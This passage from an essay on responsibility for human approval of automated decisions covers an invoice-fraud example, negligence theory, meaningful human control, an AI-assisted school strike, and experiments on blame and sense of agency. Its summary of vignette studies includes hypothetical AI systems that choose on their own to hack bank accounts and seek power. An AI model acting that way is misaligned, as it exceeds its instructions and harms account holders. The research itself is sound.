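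One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and coolant escaped, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe the valve had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. The operators made mistakes that the panel's designers had made easy to make. Dana's screen could mislead her in the same way if it showed "supplier verified" when the software had only matched a name.

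An operator in a moral crumple zone may still deserve some blame. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US crash investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little about the complacency that comes with watching automation. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. It was fair to blame her, because she could have watched the road, but she was the only one to face a criminal court for a risk that others had helped to create.

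### Blame for what nobody intended

Dana did not intend to pay a fraudster in any version, but people can be to blame for harm they did not intend. Someone is reckless if they know of a substantial and unjustified risk and take it anyway. They are negligent if they take less care than a reasonable person in their position would, even if they never think of the risk. If Dana suspects the file would reveal a problem and leaves it closed for that reason, she is reckless. In version B she looks negligent.

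How much care is reasonable? In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, the American judge Learned Hand suggested a formula. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution when

*B < P × L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose that one in 2,000 changes of bank details is fraudulent, and that opening the file would expose half of the frauds. On a £48,000 invoice, opening the file then saves an average of £12. If it takes a minute of Dana's time, it costs the company perhaps 40p. By this standard she was clearly negligent not to look.

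But Dana's carelessness caused the loss only if looking would have prevented it, and it would not have if the forgery was as good as the one in version A. An English court dealt with this problem in 1968. A night watchman who had been vomiting after drinking some tea went to a hospital, where the doctor on duty declined to examine him and sent word that he should go home. He died of arsenic poisoning. The court found that the doctor had been negligent but that the hospital was not liable, because the man would have died even with proper care. Similarly, Dana could be to blame for not looking but not for the loss of the £48,000. Her employer could reasonably discipline her either way, because the next forgery may be one that she would catch by reading it.

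Some philosophers doubt that negligence is blameworthy in itself. If a risk never occurred to someone, she did not choose to ignore it, and it is hard to see how she could have chosen to think of it. Michael Zimmerman argues that we can blame people for what they do in ignorance only if the ignorance results from something they did knowing it was wrong. Philosophers call this "tracing". For example, we can blame a drunk driver who is unable to brake in time because he could have stopped drinking earlier. Holly Smith gives the example of a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes with too much oxygen because he has not kept up with his medical journals. An approver's fault might trace back to ignoring her training on forged invoices, or to taking a job she knew she was not competent to do.

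### Why the fault lies elsewhere in version C

None of this works well in version C, where Dana has nine seconds per request and cannot open the supplier's records. She was not negligent in approving the invoice, because a reasonable person in her position would have done no better with nothing to check it against.

She is arguably not reckless either, because the risk she takes is justified for routine invoices. She knows that a few of the 400 payments an hour are probably wrong, but she can't tell which ones. She could avoid the risk only by refusing everything, which would leave honest suppliers unpaid and probably get her fired. The risk would not be justified if the stakes were much higher. A person with nine seconds to approve each air strike should refuse to continue, even if it ends her career.

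Tracing requires an earlier choice whose results the person could have foreseen. Manuel Vargas (2005) objects in *The Trouble with Tracing* that people often could not have known where their earlier choices would lead. If Dana took the job when the quota was 60 an hour and she could open the records, then taking it was not a choice to approve payments blindly. Ignoring the training doesn't make her to blame either, because knowing how to spot a forged letter doesn't help someone who can't open it.

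She did carry on, however. If she knew for months that her approvals were worthless and told nobody, she is to blame for keeping quiet and for certifying checks she had not made. This is a real fault, but much smaller than carelessly losing £48,000, and she would be guilty of it even if no fraudster had ever written to the company.

The choices that made checking impossible were the more serious faults. Whoever set the quota could have worked out that it left nine seconds per invoice. They could also have set the system to hold only the invoices with new bank details until someone phoned the supplier, which would have cost a few pounds each time. They were therefore negligent by Hand's formula, even though Dana was not.

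The people who design the screen also affect how many bad proposals get through. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the best prompt more than halved the share of bad requests that people approved. If the system pays automatically when nobody objects, or highlights "approve" in advance, whoever chose that default largely decided what happens when the approver isn't paying attention.

The designers and suppliers of a system are not always at fault when an approver misses something. A designer may have tested the approval screen with real approvers and fixed what confused them. When several companies supply parts of a system, each may have taken reasonable care, and the combination may still fail in a way none of them could have foreseen. Nobody would then be to blame, whether or not someone approved the action, and the parties would only have to settle who bears the loss.

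### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have long demanded "meaningful human control" over the use of force, without agreeing on what it is. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it, building on Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility. The "system" includes both the machine and the people and organisations around it.

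They call the first condition *tracking*. The system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, including moral ones, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They call the second *tracing*, in a slightly different sense from the one above. What the system does must be traceable to at least one designer or user who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold her responsible for what it does.

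A payment system tracks the company's reasons for avoiding fraud only if signs of fraud would stop a payment. Dana's click in version C doesn't help, because she would have approved the payment anyway. But another part of the system might stop it, such as an automatic check that the account holder's name matches the supplier's. Someone else might also satisfy the tracing condition, perhaps a finance director who knows how the software fails and accepts responsibility for using it. So the payments could be under meaningful human control even though Dana, as a rubber stamp, contributes nothing to it. Removing her would not weaken that control, and it would make it clearer whom to hold responsible.

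The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count. The manager who set the quota wanted invoices cleared quickly, and the arrangement in version C responds very well to that reason. A company that chose which reasons to count could meet the condition without protecting anybody.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts range from 156 in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) to at least 175 in Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026).

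The US military was using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence from many sources. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

The most detailed account of how the school became a target comes from officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review, who spoke to Bloomberg. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises what they said. US databases listed the compound as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. But a wall seems to have separated the school from the neighbouring base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls and playground markings. An analyst noticed changes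 in 2019 and recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag outdated records, though it is unclear why. Work on target lists took minutes instead of hours. US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, a pace that the officials said left less time for extra confirmation. The US command responsible for the region had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the site before the launch.

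There is strong evidence that the United States carried out the strike, although it has not publicly accepted responsibility. In March, President Trump told reporters he believed Iran had done it. The same month, Turse reported a preliminary US military finding that American forces had hit the school through a "targeting error". A US official later told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been struck. O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November.

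Accounts differ on how much Maven contributed. Early in the investigation, officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg six months later listed overreliance on Maven as one of three failures, alongside bad intelligence and old satellite images. Both could be right. The mistaken label was years old, and Maven may have mattered mainly because people trusted it to catch such mistakes.

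Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. After the strike, it added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a proposed target, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies. So the check that some users wrongly assumed they had was technically possible. That doesn't settle whether Palantir should have offered it earlier or the Pentagon should have asked for it. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

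In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. EconoTimes notes that this was his own assessment and that the official findings are unpublished. He is probably right, since Bloomberg described Maven as informing human decisions and did not report that it ordered or carried out the attack. But his statement does not address what that person saw, how long they had, or whether they could have discovered that the building was a school. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time for reviewing targets is "exceedingly small", which makes it hard to ensure meaningful human control.

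Suppose the officer who approved the strike had a file that described an IRGC facility and showed no sign of a school, and the officer had no way to look further. The officer's position would then resemble Dana's in version C, but the duty to stop and demand better information would be far stronger because so many lives were at stake. Approving the strike would be reckless if the officer knew that nobody had recently checked what the building was.

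The UN mission did find recklessness, but by the United States and not by a named officer. Torpey quotes its conclusions that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence" and that the US had aimed at the school building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian. The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that this was a war crime, which is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the mission also rejected the possibility that missiles meant for the neighbouring base had hit the school by accident.

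An action can be intentional under one description but not under another. The strike on that building was intentional, but those responsible may not have intentionally struck a school. They were still reckless if they knew the building might be one. A state can also be reckless through decisions that no individual approver made, such as cutting the teams that protect civilians while demanding a faster pace.

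### Does one person's fault reduce another's?

After a disaster, everyone involved has a reason to blame someone else. But under a California law enacted in 2025, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. If the law applied to Dana's case, neither her employer nor the software's maker could defend itself by saying that the system had picked the account on its own.

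Defendants can still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault, so the software's maker could argue that Dana's approval was the real cause. Since defendants can no longer blame the machine, they may have more reason to blame the approver. Blaming Dana would usually help her employer less, because employers are generally liable for what their employees do within the scope of their jobs.

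Blame does not have to add up to 100%. A court comparing fault does typically give each party a percentage, so a larger share for Dana means a smaller one for somebody else. That makes sense for compensation, because the victim should recover the £48,000 only once.

Blomberg holds that Stringer and Omar can each be *fully* blameworthy for killing Mouzone. He means that neither has an excuse, and that each deserves blame in proportion to the harm he intended and foresaw. Omar does not become half as guilty when we learn that Stringer set him up to do it. Blomberg thinks people can also be responsible for wrongs they recklessly or negligently lead others to commit, though they are then less than fully blameworthy. The manager who set Dana's quota could be to blame in this way for careless approvals he made likely but never wanted.

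Bazargan-Forward (2016), in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, likewise rejects the idea that another person's choice weakens the responsibility that passes through it, as a resistor weakens a current. He imagines a construction worker who carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight. A vandal takes it for a joyride and damages someone's property. The worker is partly responsible for the damage, but this does not lessen the vandal's responsibility. Bazargan-Forward argues that the vandal also wronged the worker, by exploiting his mistake in a way that makes the worker liable for damage he never wanted. By similar reasoning, the fraudster wronged Dana as well as the company, because he used her click to commit a theft she may now have to answer for.

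Criminal law more readily lets a later act cancel an earlier person's responsibility. Bazargan-Forward quotes a principle from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré that a second person's "free, deliberate and informed" intervention normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility, provided that the second intended the harm or recklessly risked it. A rubber-stamp approval is not deliberate and is seldom informed. So even under this principle, the less thought an approver gives to a proposal, the less her approval can excuse the people who put it in front of her, including her employer.

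Other people's faults can still affect how much Dana is to blame. In version C, her employer's conduct reduces her blame because it took away her chance to check the payment, not because the employer has taken a share that would otherwise be hers. In version B, she had that chance. If the software's maker had ignored reports of similar frauds, the maker is also to blame, but that doesn't reduce Dana's blame, because she had a minute to look at the invoice and spent two seconds on it.

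## Whom do people blame, and do approvers feel that they acted?

If the arguments so far are right, Dana deserves more blame in version B than in version C, but a jury or an angry employer might disagree. Psychologists have given members of the public similar stories, in which a person and an AI system both contribute to harm, and asked who was responsible. They have also put people at the controls of automated systems and asked whether the result felt like their own doing.

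### The nurse who had to say yes

*In the loop, out of sync*, an anonymised abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, reports a study in which 260 people read about Astra, an AI system that sorts hospital patients by urgency. In the story, Astra misclassifies a patient, who dies a preventable death. Participants rated the moral responsibility of Astra, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it. Some read that Astra's decisions needed the nurse's authorisation, others that the nurse could step in when necessary, and the rest that humans had given up control once Astra was running.

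Participants held the nurse about equally responsible whether the nurse had to authorise each decision or could only intervene. The nurse's responsibility rating changed sharply, by more than 1.39 standard deviations, only when the nurse had no control. Astra's rating was effectively the same in all three versions.

A nurse who authorises a decision acts, while a nurse who could have intervened may only have failed to act. That difference matters for deciding who acted, but it hardly affected judgements of responsibility. This may be because the nurse could have prevented the death in both cases. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues report in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* that people blame a human more for an AI system's mistake if the human could have taken control. Readers of a short story may also not have thought much about how the two arrangements would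 differ on a busy ward.

A further 520 people read about the same three arrangements, but half of them also read that the hospital had failed to meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions for meaningful human control. This raised the ratings of the IT staff and the board without lowering the nurse's. The effect is "pronounced" according to the abstract, but it accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the IT staff's ratings and 3% in the board's. Elish worried that operators would shield the people behind a system from blame, but these participants blamed those people somewhat more when the hospital had failed to meet the conditions.

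The version in which the nurse must authorise each decision describes a real approval. But the experiments varied the nurse's powers and the quality of the system's design, not how carefully the nurse reviewed the case, so they can't show whether people would distinguish a deliberate approval from a rubber stamp.

### The reviewer who confirmed

Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, came closer to that distinction. They had 300 adults aged 18 to 35, none of them legal experts, read about a legal decision that gave too little weight to mitigating information. Each participant read one of three accounts of how a human reviewer and an AI system had reached the decision. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, including how far the decision seemed to be the reviewer's own.

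| The AI's part | The reviewer's part | Reviewer responsible | AI responsible | Reviewer's own decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found and organised documents | Assessed the evidence and made the recommendation | 5.56 | 1.99 | 5.66 |
| Made a recommendation and gave reasons | Could inspect the evidence and revise or reject the recommendation | 4.44 | 3.22 | 4.70 |
| Did most of the analysis | Mainly checked for obvious procedural errors, then confirmed | 3.87 | 4.76 | 3.88 |

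A reviewer who makes the recommendation herself is not an approver. One who can inspect and reject the AI's recommendation can approve it deliberately, while one who checks only the procedure is close to a rubber stamp. The more the AI did, the less participants thought the decision belonged to the reviewer, and the less responsible they held her for it.

It is hard to say why, because the stories changed several things at once. As the AI took on more of the work, the reviewer also had less authority and fewer opportunities to intervene, and any of these changes could have lowered her rating. The story about procedural checks also fits both a reviewer who could have studied the evidence but didn't bother and one who had no real chance to. A low rating would let the first reviewer off too lightly, as it would Dana in version B, but it would be fair to the second, who is like Dana in version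 C.

Liu and Li also averaged several kinds of responsibility into one score, including legal responsibility, blame and a duty to prevent errors. Participants' ratings of whether the decision was the reviewer's own come closer to measuring attributability. But participants had just read how much of the decision she had made herself, so their ratings may partly restate what the story told them.

### Who chose to hack the bank?

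*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports experiments in which British and American participants read about an AI system and a user who together caused people to lose money from their bank accounts. Participants rated how much each had caused the loss, from 0 to 100. In some versions the researchers swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking.

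| What happened | Human as cause | AI as cause |
|---|---|---|
| Human told the AI to make money by hacking, and it did | 82 | 62 |
| Human told the AI to make money, and it chose to hack | 51 | 80 |
| AI told the human to make money by hacking, and she did | 84 | 56 |
| AI told the human to make money, and she chose to hack | 93 | 27 |

When the human gave the instruction, participants saw whoever had chosen the means as the main cause. Whether the AI had also chosen the goal made little difference. In a version where the AI decided on its own to seek power and hacked the accounts to get money, it scored 78 as a cause and the human scored 48.

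The swapped versions also show that people always rated a human higher than an AI in the same role, whether that role was giving the instruction or carrying it out. Even when the AI specified the hacking and the human only obeyed, people thought the human was more of a cause. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI following orders as less free to refuse than a human would be.

An experiment with two humans supports this. In Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado's *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events* (2024), Adam instructs Ben to attack Veronica, who dies of her injuries. Participants rated Ben's causal responsibility at 90 and Adam's at 75. This is the reverse of the result with an obedient AI, where the human who gave the order scored higher than the AI that carried it out.

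None of the hacking stories includes an approval. In the closest one, the AI proposes the hacking and the human goes along with it. The human's high score suggests that people would see an approver as more of a cause than the system that made the proposal, but this human also does the hacking herself, which an approver leaves to the system. A better test would change the story in which the AI chooses to hack, so that the AI first asks the user, "Shall I hack these accounts?", and she clicks yes. She would then know about the hacking without having thought of it herself. Her score might stay near 51 or rise to the 82 that people gave a user who ordered the hacking.

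Some results are hard to defend as judgements about what the user did. When the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, the score of a user who had only asked for money fell from 51 to 25, although she had done the same thing. Adding a developer who had skipped security tests also lowered the user's score, even though in that version she had left the system unsupervised.

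People sometimes seem to treat blame as though it had to add up to 100%. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found that blaming one agent more reduced blame for the other, whether the agents were humans or machines. But the nurse's rating did not fall when the IT staff's rose, so this is not a general rule.

Plenty of people blame machines, although many philosophers think this makes no sense. In an experiment in the United States, Japan and Germany, *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* found that participants on average rated AI systems' moral responsibility above the midpoint of the scale. They also blamed a human and a robot working together in a military setting about as much as two humans. An employer who says nobody is to blame because a machine did it will probably not persuade the public.

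### Why the nurse and the reviewer got different ratings

The two sets of results about responsibility seem to conflict. People held Liu and Li's reviewer less responsible as the AI did more, but they held the nurse equally responsible whether the nurse had a power to intervene or a duty to authorise.

However, the experiments changed different things. The hospital story changed whether Astra had to wait for the nurse, but Astra assessed the patients in every version. The legal story changed both how much of the assessment the AI did and what the reviewer could do about it. People may mainly ask whether the human could have prevented the harm, which would explain why the nurse's rating changed only when the nurse lost control, and why the reviewer's fell as her opportunities to intervene shrank. But the reviewer's rating may instead have fallen because she did less of the thinking, and the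 legal story can't separate these explanations.

Liu and Li propose varying the reviewer's real power separately from the AI's role. Dana's invoice would make a suitable story for such a study, with three details changed independently:

- The payment needs Dana's approval, or it goes ahead unless she objects.
- The agent only collects the documents, or it also assesses whether the invoice is genuine.
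- Dana has a minute and access to the supplier's file, or nine seconds and no access.

This gives eight versions, so 100 readers for each would take 800 people. If readers care whether Dana could have prevented the loss, her rating should drop when she has no access to the file, whatever the agent did. If they care who did the thinking, her rating should drop when the agent assesses the invoice, even if she could have checked it. In the versions where Dana has access, the researchers could also vary whether she opened the file, which would show whether people distinguish version A from version B.

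The study would need to ask separately whether Dana paid the fraudster, whether the choice of account reflected her judgement, and whether she deserves blame, because a single question about responsibility would mix these up again. The study should also include some payments that turn out well, since people may be more willing to blame an approver for a bad result than to credit her with a good one.

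### How researchers measure the feeling of having acted

Psychologists call the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events the "sense of agency". They can measure it by asking people how far they felt they caused something, or less directly through an illusion about time. People who deliberately press a key and then hear a tone tend to judge the gap between the two as shorter than it was. If a magnetic pulse to the brain makes their finger move, the gap seems longer. Researchers call the shortening "intentional binding" and use it as a sign that a person feels she produced the result.

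Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both methods in an experiment much like an approval. Thirteen people supervised a simulated aircraft and had to steer it away from other traffic. In the least automated condition, they chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. In the second, the computer chose the heading and they set and engaged it. In the third, the computer chose and set the heading and they only pressed the button. In the fourth, the computer did all three steps.

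With each step towards automation, participants felt less strongly that they had caused the manoeuvre, and they judged the gap between its start and the result to be longer. The button press was the same in three of the conditions, so the difference between those conditions came from how much participants had done beforehand. They still felt more involved when they pressed the button than when they only watched. The experiment was small and did not compare participants who had checked the computer's heading with participants who hadn't, the comparison that matters most for approvals.

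Having a real choice also affects how responsible people feel. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, but for some participants an AI system had greyed out all except four, two or one. They could also reject every action. The last emergency always ended in a crash.

Participants with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the other participants did, and felt that they had caused it less and known less about it. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. Dana was essentially in the same position as the participants with a single action to accept or reject, who rejected it in only 22 of about 700 decisions. But rejecting it could not save the drone, so they were partly right to feel less responsible, whereas Dana's refusal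 would have kept the £48,000 in the company's account.

This suggests a fairly easy change to approval screens. If Dana could choose between paying now and holding the payment until the supplier confirms the new account by phone, she might feel more responsible for her choice. Holding the payment would have to be a real option, and Faas and colleagues warn designers against pseudo-choices. But people who feel more responsible don't necessarily choose better. The drone overseers with one option made the best decisions, because the AI had removed the wrong ones.

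### Giving an order and feeling that one did it

People who act through others often say they are responsible without showing the usual signs of feeling that they acted. In Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard's *Only giving orders?* (2018), groups of three women took turns as commander, agent and victim. The commander ordered the agent either to give the victim a painful electric shock or not to, and the commander and agent each earned €0.05 per shock. Participants rated themselves 81.5% responsible as commanders, which was not significantly below the 89% they gave themselves as agents who chose freely. As agents following orders, they rated themselves 41% responsible.

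Measured by the time estimates, however, giving the order felt no more like acting than watching did. Commanders estimated the gap between the agent's keypress and the tone that followed at 477 milliseconds when they gave the order and 475 when they only watched. Agents who chose freely estimated it at 437.

Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, found a similar split when a computer came between a person's action and its outcome. In a simple game, a participant pressed a key, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right", and a ghost moved that way, winning or losing points. The 47 participants included in the analysis showed binding between their keypress and the voice, but not between the voice and the ghost's movement. When asked directly, they mostly said they had caused the movement if they had picked the direction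 with an arrow key, and mostly said they had not if they had pressed the space bar and the computer had picked at random.

The lack of binding is hard to interpret because the delay before the ghost moved began with the computer's voice, not the participant's keypress. The participants' direct answers are more useful, and suggest that people take ownership of a result when their instruction specified it. An approver who understands exactly which payment she is approving may therefore be more willing to call it hers. But no one in the game read a proposal and approved it. Participants with arrow keys made the choice themselves, and those with the space bar didn't know what the computer would choose.

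### What the measures miss

If binding and direct questions measured the same feeling, they should rise and fall together. They did in Berberian and colleagues' experiment, but elsewhere they have moved in opposite directions. PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* describes an experiment in which people had to stop a shape on a screen, sometimes with an artificial agent called Bobby present. When Bobby could also act, people reported less control but showed more binding. When Bobby could only watch, both measures were the same as when people worked alone.

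In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), military cadets who played drone operators reported feeling less responsible when an AI system advised them, whether its advice was aggressive or cautious. But the implicit measure of agency rose when the decision was morally difficult.

Binding may not measure agency very well. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, reviews evidence that binding can also occur because people see one event as the cause of another or can predict the result. Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard (2025), in *Intentional binding decreases during learning*, found that in some conditions binding weakened as people learned when to act, although one might expect them to feel more in control as they improved.

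A more serious gap for approvals is that researchers have mostly studied how people experience moving and producing effects. Kong argues that they have rarely measured the experience of *deciding*, which can occur without any movement. Dana makes the same movement in versions A and B, and the same payment follows. The versions differ in whether she made up her mind about the account. Binding tasks also use delays of a few seconds at most, so they could not be used on a payment that leaves the bank at midnight.

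People can also feel capable in general without feeling that they did a particular thing. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026), many of the 51 daily chatbot users interviewed in the United States, Germany and Singapore said AI had made them more able to shape their lives. One business owner kept that view even after her chatbot failed, ten hours before a meeting, to produce a promised investor presentation. A finance manager could likewise feel that AI agents let her run a whole department, and still feel that none of the day's payments was her doing.

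### Can a feeling or a survey settle who acted?

A person can feel that she did something she didn't do. Didion and colleagues describe an experiment by Daniel Wegner in which a participant wore a smock and kept her arms at her sides while someone behind her reached through the sleeves. If she heard instructions just before each movement, she felt some control over the other person's arms. A person can also act without feeling that he is acting, like the tenant whose standing order pays the rent while he sleeps.

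So the payment could still be Dana's act even if she says it didn't feel like hers. Her report is better evidence about whose judgement the payment expressed than about whose act it was, since someone who weighed the risk and decided to pay would usually remember doing so. But it is weak evidence even about judgement, because an approver could feel less involved in a payment she had thoroughly checked if the idea wasn't hers. The aircraft supervisors felt less involved whenever the computer chose the heading.

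It is also uncertain whether approvers' sense of agency affects what they do next. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* reports a study of self-driving cars in which people generally accepted responsibility for the car, but how much agency they felt had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control if something went wrong.

Surveys of onlookers are arguably more relevant to who acted. "Caused" and "paid" are ordinary words, so a theory about them that most competent speakers reject needs a good explanation of why those speakers are wrong. Carro and Lagnado point out that the law also relies on common sense about causes, so their results may help predict what a jury would say. But the experiments on onlookers asked who caused the harm or was responsible for it, not who did it. Someone can think that Adam is as much to blame as Ben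 for Veronica's death and still say that only Ben killed her.

People's judgements can also be mistaken by their own standards. If a reader halves a user's share of the cause because the story mentions two pieces of software instead of one, she would probably want to change her answer once she noticed. A survey that showed each reader both versions and let her revise her ratings would be better evidence of what people think than their first answers.
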